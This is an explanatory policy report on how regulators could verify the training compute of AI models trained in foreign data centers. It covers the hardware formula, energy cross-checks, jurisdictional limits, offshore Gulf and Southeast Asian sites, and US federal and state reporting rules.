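# Verifying the training compute of AI models trained in foreign data centers

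## What a verifier checks, and what is out of reach abroad

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as an addition or a multiplication. Some laws impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of FLOP to train, and developers calculate and report their models' totals themselves. A verifier is the regulator, or an auditor acting for the regulator, that checks the reported figure.

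Training compute is much harder to verify when the model is trained abroad, because the chips, electricity meter and logs are all in a country where the verifier has no authority.

### Why rules count operations

A regulator would rather know what a model can do than how much compute its training uses, but nobody can test a model before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and that capability tends to rise with it. Compute also tracks cost, according to the study, so duties based on it fall on the developers with the most money. The study adds that outsiders such as cloud companies could help check the figure without seeing how the model works. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose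 AI models* (2025) give another reason, which is that training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number.

The same guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy", and recent evidence supports that description. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Anthropic now favours a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the level it backed when it supported California's SB 53. If thresholds fall, more runs may land so close to the line that a modest error would change which side they are counted on. Outside estimates are a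 poor substitute for the records because, according to McCandlish, outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's compute and laboratories usually keep the figure secret for competitive reasons.

### The formula and its records

The European Commission accepts any method of estimation and describes two. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

| Term | Meaning | Record that proves it |
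|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | Purchase and asset lists |
| L | Length of the run in seconds | Logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips |
| H | Peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) | The manufacturer's specification |
| U | Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves | Usage records (telemetry), which machines write as they work |

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) does this for a small Italian language model. The main phase took about 235,000 chip-hours at 21% utilisation, and two later phases ran at 14% and 8%. The total was 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. As is normal, every input except the chip's peak speed came from the developer's own measurements. Even a diligent verifier would probably work from summaries,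 because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails roughly every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages over the run instead of a log for each chip.

The second method estimates training compute from the model's design. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The verifier can use this estimate as a rough check on the first method. Erben and colleagues say the two methods can differ by a factor of two even when nobody is lying, and they call only gaps above tenfold "implausible".

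Some mismatches between declared compute and the compute that chips perform result from how training compute is defined. The Commission's guidelines let developers leave out evaluations, failed experiments and "recomputation", in which chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% in the reported estimate. A verifier therefore looks for gaps too large for these exclusions and the error margin to explain.

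### A run of 16,000 chips

Suppose a developer trains a model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. The European Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 TFLOP/s (989 trillion operations per second). At 40% utilisation:

16,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is nearly five times the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. The calculation assumes that all the chips run for the full 90 days and use 16-bit numbers, the format the 989 figure applies to. The values are realistic. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s at 38–43% utilisation, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

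Suppose the developer declares only 3,200 chips and reports everything else truthfully. The formula then gives 9.84 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. The declaration doesn't look odd, because it implies 6.9 million chip-hours and there are honest runs of about that size. The Swiss model in *Apertus* (2025), for example, took about 6 million chip-hours and 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The story is harder to reconcile with the electricity meter. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling, the real run draws about 22 MW and uses about 48 GWh over the 90 days. A run on 3,200 chips would draw 4.5 MW and use 9.7 GWh, so the meter would show about five times as much energy as that run would need.

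The figure of 1.4 kW per chip is probably on the high side. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.03 to cover the other equipment, which gives 1.42 kW before cooling for a 0.7 kW H100. That is a peak figure, and real consumption is lower. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server with eight H100s drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model, or about 1 kW per chip, without cooling or a cluster network. The conclusion still holds, because if the real run drew only 1 kW per chip and the verifier allowed 1.4 kW per chip for the declared run, the meter would show about three and a half times the allowed power.

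Power estimates would be too imprecise to catch smaller lies. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts a server's power from its workload with an average error of about 11%. Estimates based on the manufacturer's rating were off by 27–37%, so a developer could understate its chip count by a quarter and stay within their margin of error.

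The developer could also understate its compute while reporting its energy use accurately, because electricity is decent evidence of how many chips ran and for how long, but much weaker evidence of how much useful arithmetic they did. It could declare all 16,000 chips and claim 8% utilisation, which again gives 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and is consistent with 48 GWh. A verifier ought to question 8%, since Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20–60%. But a developer that used 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation could claim 20%, which is within that range and would put the declared total below the threshold. The verifier would need the usage records to detect this.

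A meter measures all the electricity used behind it, not just the electricity used for training. In the follow-up Swiss project, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the computing center allocated 9 million chip-hours, while the logged training runs account for roughly 2 million. The log omits some training phases, along with evaluations, experiments and idle time. The project had no reason to hide compute, yet its ratio of 4.5 is close to the fivefold gap in the example. The developer with 48 GWh on the meter can thus reply that its other 12,800 chips were running experiments or serving customers, which the guidelines allow it to leave out. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulations that a facility's power trace could be used to distinguish training from serving users, but an experiment is often training too. The meter reading still obliges the developer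 to explain 39 GWh, and the scheduler logs then confirm or refute the explanation.

### What changes at the border

If the law authorizes it, a verifier can enter a data center in its own country, count the chips, read the electricity meter, question the operator's staff under penalty, and seize the logs if they refuse. It can do none of this in another country. Of the four terms in the formula, it can check only H, the chip's peak speed, because the manufacturer publishes it. It has to take the developer's word for N, L and U. Even H depends on which number format was used inside the data center, because an H100's peak speed is roughly twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

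It may also have the developer's paperwork, if the developer has an office or customers within its reach. Each extra document helps because a dishonest developer must make it consistent with the others, but a developer can do that. If the model in the example has 405 billion parameters, the six-times rule implies that 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 20 trillion training tokens. To hide this, the developer could claim 4 trillion tokens, 3,200 chips and 9.7 GWh, and the figures would all agree. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing documents in this way cannot detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require the authority or a third party it trusts to have access to the hardware.

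To expose false figures, a verifier needs a record that somebody else keeps, such as the power company's invoices, the data center operator's scheduler logs or the chip seller's delivery list. When a model is trained abroad, the invoices and logs are normally abroad too. This is the usual situation for a European verifier, since Erben and colleagues put about 75% of data centers outside Europe.

### The power to make a rule and the power to enforce it

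A state can still make rules about offshore runs. International law separates the power to prescribe rules from the power to enforce them through searches, seizures, arrests and compulsory questioning. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which Turkey prosecuted a French officer after a French steamer sank a Turkish ship on the high seas. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it, but it left states wide freedom to apply their laws to events elsewhere. Turkey could arrest the officer because he had come ashore in Constantinople.

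Training compute raises the same problem. A law can require a truthful figure for a run on the other side of the world, and the state that passed it still cannot send an inspector there without consent. To prescribe at all, a state needs some link to the run, and four are available:

- **Territory.** The host state, where the data center stands, can regulate the building and the people in it, and can send in its own inspectors.
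- **Nationality.** The home state, where the developer has its headquarters, can bind the company wherever it trains.
- **Market.** The market state, for present purposes mostly the EU, can make a developer's access to its users depend on what the developer discloses.
- **Origin of the chips.** The supplier state, mostly the United States, can attach conditions to the chips it allows to leave, and those conditions can follow the chips abroad.

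Only the state where a data center is located has the power to enter it. A state with one of the other links has to act on something within its own borders, such as the company's assets, its sales or its next order of chips. This pressure can make a developer hand over records, but it does not help the verifier determine whether they are genuine.

### False figures and figures nobody can check

Two hypothetical developers train in the same foreign country, and each declares 3,200 chips, 90 days and 9.84 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first did use 3,200 chips, but the second used 16,000 and broke the rule. The verifier receives identical files from both. The first developer's accurate figure is no better supported than the second's false one, because the evidence that would distinguish them is in a place the verifier cannot go.

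Treating every uncheckable figure as false would punish honest developers for the location of their data centers, but accepting every such figure would make offshore training the obvious choice for anyone with something to hide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a middle course in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A rule can make refusal to cooperate a procedural violation in itself, and a verifier may also presume that a party that refuses is hiding a substantive violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The verifier then has a case without having to prove the true figure.

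This works well against a developer that could open its records but chooses not to. It works poorly when the developer wants to cooperate but does not control the evidence, either because another company runs the data center or because the host state has a blocking law, which forbids giving records to a foreign authority or requires permission first.

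## Where frontier models are trained abroad, and who holds the records

American and Chinese developers both use data centers abroad, and most of the attention so far has gone to sites in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Companies are fairly open about how much power these sites will draw and how many chips they will hold, but they say much less about what the chips will be used for. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly confirmed training run of a frontier model (one near the limit of current capability) at any of the sites below, although there is one specific allegation.

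### Why developers build abroad

Electricity is the main reason for building AI data centers abroad. A large one can need gigawatts, and connecting it to the grid takes years in some parts of the United States, according to *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings. Permits, scarce equipment and a shortage of skilled builders can add to the wait, and some American counties have put a moratorium on new data centers. When the San Francisco cloud company Together AI announced a Saudi site in August, the Washington Examiner linked the move to this resistance in *American AI startup to set up camp in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Brookings acknowledges that the United States still gets power to data centers faster than most countries.

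Some governments abroad offer plentiful energy, quick permits and subsidies. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can also invest their sovereign wealth in the infrastructure. Training is easier to move abroad than serving users, because distance slows answers to users but hardly affects a training run.

Brookings names four risks for the United States: theft of chips or of model weights (a trained model's parameters), the legal powers of the host government, dependence on that government, and physical attack. Two of these also affect the verification of training compute. A host government may be able to make a company disclose data or change how it operates, so the records a foreign verifier wants are subject to the host country's law. Physical attacks can split those records between countries. After Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March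 2026, Amazon moved computing work to other regions, as Hancock reported in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (2026). A training run moved to another country partway through would leave logs and meter readings in both.

### The Gulf

The largest plan is Abu Dhabi's UAE–US AI Campus, which would eventually reach 5 GW. At full capacity it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The partners said in their 2025 announcement that G42 would build the cluster and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data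 center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), gave 2026 as the start date for the first 200 MW. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described that start as expected.

Even 200 MW is about nine times the power of the 16,000-chip run in the previous section, so the site could host several runs above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold at once. However, the partners have only described using it to serve users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. OpenAI's newer agreements in Abu Dhabi cover energy, investment and public-sector applications, as Lee reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026). None of this rules out training, since the same chips can usually both train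 models and serve users.

The site and its ownership may change. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that the later phases will probably be spread across the UAE, with some facilities underground, to protect them from Iranian missiles and drones. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. It has also held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Hancock's article. US export rules let G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027, as long as its structure stays the same. A sale could give the US government an American owner to question about the data centers, but their meters would still be in the UAE.

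Saudi Arabia has more projects, but most are still only plans. Its national champion is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. In early 2026, the total capacity of all data centers in the country, including those not used for AI, was 467 MW.

The clearest case of Humain capacity already running is a cluster of AMD chips. AMD (2026) announced in August that the cluster was live, serving customers inside and outside Saudi Arabia, and available for everything "from model training to inferencing" (running a finished model to serve users). AMD didn't give the cluster's size or name a customer that had trained a model there. AMD, Humain and the network company Cisco plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027.

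The stated uses of the planned sites vary. Together AI describes its 250 MW data center with Humain as being for both inference and training. Covington (2025), the law firm that advised the chipmaker Qualcomm on its 200 MW deal with Humain, mentions only inference. Elon Musk's xAI plans a 500 MW site with Humain, starting with 50 MW, as Argaam reported in *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500-MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). The plan is to deploy xAI's Grok models across Saudi Arabia, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. The site would be xAI's first major computing site outside the United States. Humain also has a deal with Amazon and Nvidia to put 150,000 Nvidia chips in a new "AI Zone" in Riyadh, according to Fortune (2025), and Amazon expects to serve customers in the region and internationally.

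A smaller deal would worry a verifier most. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW of additional Nvidia capacity, including 50 MW for an unnamed US customer. EconoTimes's *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) puts the whole expansion at about 27,000 chips. If chips are allocated in proportion to power, the customer would get about 16,000. Even with H100s at 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in under three weeks, and the planned chips are faster. A verifier could use the announcement to estimate roughly how much the customer could train, but would not know which company to ask about it.

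### Southeast Asia

Southeast Asia's appeal is partly political. The region wants to do business with both Washington and Beijing, so American chips can meet Chinese demand there, according to Wen's *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026). *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that American and Chinese technology giants are spending billions on enormous data centers in Malaysia. Contracted capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article by the Chinese magazine Caijing. That figure isn't specific to AI, and contracted capacity can far exceed what has been built.

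The Caijing article also has the best evidence that Chinese developers train in the region. Several people in the data center business told the magazine that many Chinese AI companies now "train abroad, infer at home", meaning they train on rented chips overseas and serve users from data centers in China. This is decent evidence that offshore runs happen, though it doesn't help a verifier find any particular one. At the time, renting chips remotely was mostly legal under US export rules, which restricted where the physical chips could go. It could become illegal if, for example, the renter used a shell company to hide who controlled it. Shell companies also make verification harder, because the customer named on an invoice may not be the developer.

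The one specific allegation is about Thailand. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wrote on social media that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand to get around US export controls. China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day that it opposed turning technology and trade into political weapons. The claim is still an allegation, and even if it is true, a verifier can get only H, the chip's peak speed, from a chip model and a country.

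Chinese demand for these sites may soon fall. In early November 2026, Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington could tighten its rules, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Days later, the United States restricted China's remote access to chips in overseas data centers, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). By December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). A training run that moves from Johor to China is still offshore for a European or American verifier, and is probably harder to check.

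Indonesia is the least documented of the four countries. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) lists it with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as facing tighter US restrictions on AI chips, but public reporting doesn't seem to tie any particular Indonesian site to frontier training.

Singapore invoices are a poor guide to where Nvidia's chips are. Customers with a Singapore billing address account for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, according to the Caijing article, but more than 99% of the chips billed there end up elsewhere, as large cloud companies distribute them to data centers across Southeast Asia. Nvidia has stressed that the billing address is not the delivery address.

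### Megaspeed

US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) set out the history of the case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that licenses chip exports, visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

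Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspections and takes export law seriously. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). On 23 November the Commerce Department added the company to its trade blacklist, and the next day Singapore's prime minister said his country's own investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). The blacklisting is not a conviction, and the accusation concerns where chips went rather than how much computation anyone ran on them.

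Whatever its outcome, the case illustrates what a foreign authority can get. The United States could request the sales records from Nvidia because Nvidia is an American company, but its agents went with the local police to see the premises in Singapore. Seventeen months later, the company they visited was still arranging a count of its chips, so even N, the simplest number in the formula, can take a long time to settle.

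### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Data centers are often run by companies from other countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which covers 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They asked the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about "sovereign compute projects" for each of 193 countries, then searched by hand where it returned nothing clear. Human reviewers checked every entry against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. In this study, an operator is a company that runs the facility or provides cloud services from it.

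US companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share by value is 56%. Chinese companies operate 5% by value, which is probably an underestimate because China publishes little about its data centers. Projects with unidentified operators make up 36% of the value, so the US share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%.

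Richardson and colleagues weighted by investment because most projects don't publish their chip counts. Investment is a rough proxy because construction costs differ between countries, large buyers get discounts, and money can also go into infrastructure that does no computing. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes two loans that Humain took out in November 2026. One, of up to $293 million, pays for chips that draw about 25 MW. The other, of up to $373 million, pays for grid connections for as much as 1 GW of future capacity, so a dataset weighted by investment would give the grid connections more weight than the chips.

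Data collection also stopped in the third quarter of 2024, before Humain existed or Stargate UAE was announced, and the dataset mixes planned projects with finished ones. If Humain came close to its targets, the share of local operators would rise.

The study combines its 48% with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. This gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76, so the US government might have some legal claim over about three quarters of global capacity. Richardson and colleagues distinguish a legal claim from control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host state. The European Union is in a much weaker position. European companies working abroad belong to the group of foreign operators from outside the United States and China, which runs 12% of the projects but accounts for a negligible share of the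 value.

### Who holds the records

A developer that trains abroad can do so under three basic arrangements:

- **Its own facility.** The developer runs the data center and controls the chips. Google is an example of a company that both develops models and operates data centers in many countries.
- **A rented multinational cloud.** The developer rents chips from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which runs the data center and is itself foreign to the host state.
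- **A local operator with a foreign tenant.** The developer rents from a company based in the host state, as Humain's foreign customers do.

The table lists who usually holds each record and, after the colon, which states can order that holder to produce it. It identifies these states by links of territory and nationality, as Richardson and colleagues do. "Cloud state" means the country where the cloud company is headquartered.

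| Record | Developer's own facility | Rented multinational cloud | Local operator, foreign tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset lists | Developer: home state, host state | Cloud company: cloud state, host state | Operator: host state |
| Scheduler logs | Developer: home state, host state | Developer, for its jobs: home state. Cloud company, for the chips it allotted: cloud state, host state | Developer, for its jobs: home state. Operator, for the chips it allotted: host state |
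| Invoices | Developer, for chips and power: home state, host state | Cloud company: cloud state, host state. Developer's copies: home state | Operator: host state. Developer's copies: home state |
| Power data | Power company: host state. Developer's copies: home state, host state | Power company: host state. Cloud company's copies: cloud state, host state | Power company and operator: host state |

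Under every arrangement, the chip seller's delivery records are an extra source, and the supplier state can order the seller to produce them. The market state is left out because it usually has power only over the developer's sales. An order for records can fail because of a blocking law or a cloud company's court challenge.

In the rented arrangements, both the landlord and the tenant hold scheduler logs, because tenants often run their own scheduling software. When they do, the landlord still knows how many chips it supplied and for how long, which gives N and an upper limit on L. It may not know which of the tenant's jobs were training, or how efficiently they ran.

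If a developer trains a model in its own facility, its home state can compel disclosure of nearly all the records, but the developer wrote all of them except the power company's data. A multinational cloud company keeps records that the developer can't easily alter. If both companies are American, the US government can compel disclosure of both sets and compare them, but a European verifier can't. A local operator also keeps independent records, but only the host state can compel their disclosure, so the home state has to rely on the developer's copies, which it has the least reason to trust.

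Projects often mix these arrangements. At Stargate UAE, an Emirati company leads the project and American companies are supposed to operate the cluster, so the US government could probably demand the logs but not the power company's readings. A developer that rented chips at Together AI's site in Saudi Arabia might have an invoice from San Francisco for chips on Humain's premises, and Together AI might have only the meter readings that Humain passed on.

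## Reporting duties that follow the company and duties that follow the territory

A government can base a duty to report large training runs on the developer's nationality, the cluster's location, or whether the developer does business in the country. A duty based on nationality misses foreign developers, one based on location misses every run abroad, and one based on doing business misses any model that its developer keeps out of the local market. The United States drafted a federal rule based mainly on nationality and then dropped it. Three states have since passed their own laws, but none requires a developer to state how much compute it used.

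### The federal rule, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report (Federal Register, 2023). Developers of "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duties began at 10²⁶ training operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster.

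The order applied to "companies" and did not specify their nationality. In September 2024, BIS, the department's export-control agency, proposed a rule that would require only a "covered U.S. person" to report (Federal Register, 2024). The term meant US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law "including foreign branches", and any individual located in the United States.

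The proposal would have required a US company to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, wherever it took place, so an American developer training in Riyadh would have had the same duty as one training in Texas. It is less clear whether the duty would have applied if the developer had set up a Saudi subsidiary to do the training. Unlike a branch, a subsidiary is legally a separate company, formed under another country's law, and the proposal didn't mention foreign subsidiaries.

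Foreign companies mostly did not have to report training runs they carried out in the United States. The last part of the definition covers people located in the country, but only individuals. A foreign developer could therefore have rented chips in Texas without reporting the run, unless it rented them through a company formed under US law. An American company that rented out the chips would have had to report the cluster if it was large enough, and a separate 2024 proposal would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

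The threshold for reporting a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak speed, or roughly half that number at 8-bit speed. A cluster of 16,000 H100s is far below this threshold, but at 40% utilisation it could pass 10²⁶ operations in about six months. Many sites that could train a reportable model would therefore have fallen outside the duty to report clusters, so a verifier would have depended on the duty to report training runs.

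Each quarter, a covered developer had to tell BIS about any reportable run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the developer had 30 days to answer. A developer that later had nothing to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds.

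BIS did not have to ask for the compute figure, but it could have. It would also have had unusually strong means of checking the answer, because the rule rested on the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. BIS couldn't have used these powers to enter a data center in Riyadh without Saudi consent, but it could have ordered the American developer to produce its copies of the scheduler logs and questioned the developer's engineers under oath. It would often have known about a run before it started, in time to tell the developer which records to keep.

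BIS collected answers once, through a mandatory survey in January 2024. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rule, which cited the order as part of its legal authority, was still a proposal at the time. Trump's order on advanced models, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, expands voluntary oversight but does not require licensing or advance clearance.

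### California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training based on feedback). The laws put their main duties on "large" developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year together with their affiliates. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

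California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any "person who has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It doesn't require the developer, the cluster or the users to be in California. Read literally, it covers a laboratory in Shenzhen that has never had a Californian customer, although a California court would need some connection to the state before it could hear a case against that laboratory.

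The law gives a verifier little useful information. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts, and a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. The law doesn't require any developer to publish a compute figure or the location of the data center. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making them about compliance with their frameworks, but a false compute figure doesn't clearly fall under either ban.

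SB 53 also protects employees who report violations. This could help with a foreign run because employees may already know how many chips the company used, while investigators might need a search warrant to find out. However, the law's special protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, which probably excludes an engineer who schedules jobs on a cluster in Johor.

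The legislature anticipated the problem of verification. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider their "external verifiability", meaning whether anyone other than the developer can tell who is covered. These reviews could lead to a better threshold, but they do not give the department access to any records.

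**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, limits the law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State".

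A model trained entirely in Abu Dhabi falls under the act if its developer offers it to New Yorkers. It may also be covered if staff in Manhattan designed it or managed the training run, since it would then be partly developed in the state. The act doesn't apply if the developer does all the work outside New York and uses the model only in its own offices in another state.

Large developers must file a statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the developer's names, main address, New York offices, major owners and contacts, but not its data centers. The office can add reporting requirements that help safety and transparency, so it could probably ask for compute figures and the locations of training runs without a new statute. This seems the easiest way to get compute figures from developers under current state law.

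**Illinois.** Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. From January 2027, it requires a similar filing from large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model partly in the state. Its other duties have no such location condition, so as written they reach as far as California's.

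Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its safety framework and publishes what it must. An earlier text of the bill gives the auditor all the materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. To check that the developer has published a report for every frontier model, a thorough auditor might well request the training records to see which models passed 10²⁶, but the bill doesn't tell the auditor to recalculate anything.

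Audits also don't help when a developer never admits that it is covered. A company that trains a model abroad with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but puts 9 × 10²⁵ in its own records has no reason to file a statement or hire an auditor. In all three states, the duties depend on a compute figure that the developer calculates itself, and a developer below the threshold doesn't have to tell anyone. The BIS proposal would at least have required developers that had reported once to keep confirming that they had nothing new to report.

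### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

At the federal level, the main commitment is now voluntary. In September 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves", and the accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

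The accord covers a developer because the developer signed it, wherever its data centers are. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six signatories, all American, are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and that they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. An auditor hired by a company could in principle read records from its foreign sites, since the auditor would have the company's permission. But news coverage of the accord mentions no compute threshold, no duty to report compute and no specific commitment about foreign data centers.

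*The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
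- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This could work well for a model trained abroad, because a regulator that can withhold approval has a way to insist on seeing the records.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could presumably see whatever the company's own systems show about a foreign cluster, though not the host country's electricity meters.

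None of the three is law, and Congress can still change the definitions and thresholds that would decide which foreign runs count.

### Four cases

The table shows which training runs above 10²⁶ operations each rule covers. "American" and "foreign" describe where a developer was formed or where a data center is located. The BIS column is historical, and the table leaves out the federal bills because their scope is unsettled. Unlike Illinois's other duties, its filing requirement has the same in-state condition as New York's act.

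| Developer and facility | BIS proposal (2024) | California and Illinois | New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American developer, American facility | Yes | Yes | If the developer develops, deploys or operates the model partly in the state | If the developer signed |
| American developer, foreign facility | Yes, but doubtful if a foreign subsidiary trains the model | Yes | Same condition | If the developer signed; no known rule on foreign sites |
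| Foreign developer, American facility | Only if it trains through a company formed under US law | Yes | Same condition | No foreign signatory |
| Foreign developer, foreign facility | No | Yes on paper; in court, only with some link to the state | Same condition | No foreign signatory |

The earlier example run on 16,000 H100s used 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the 10²⁶ threshold in the three state laws and the BIS proposal. Under these rules, neither an American nor an Emirati developer would have to report the run, whether it took place in Texas or Riyadh.

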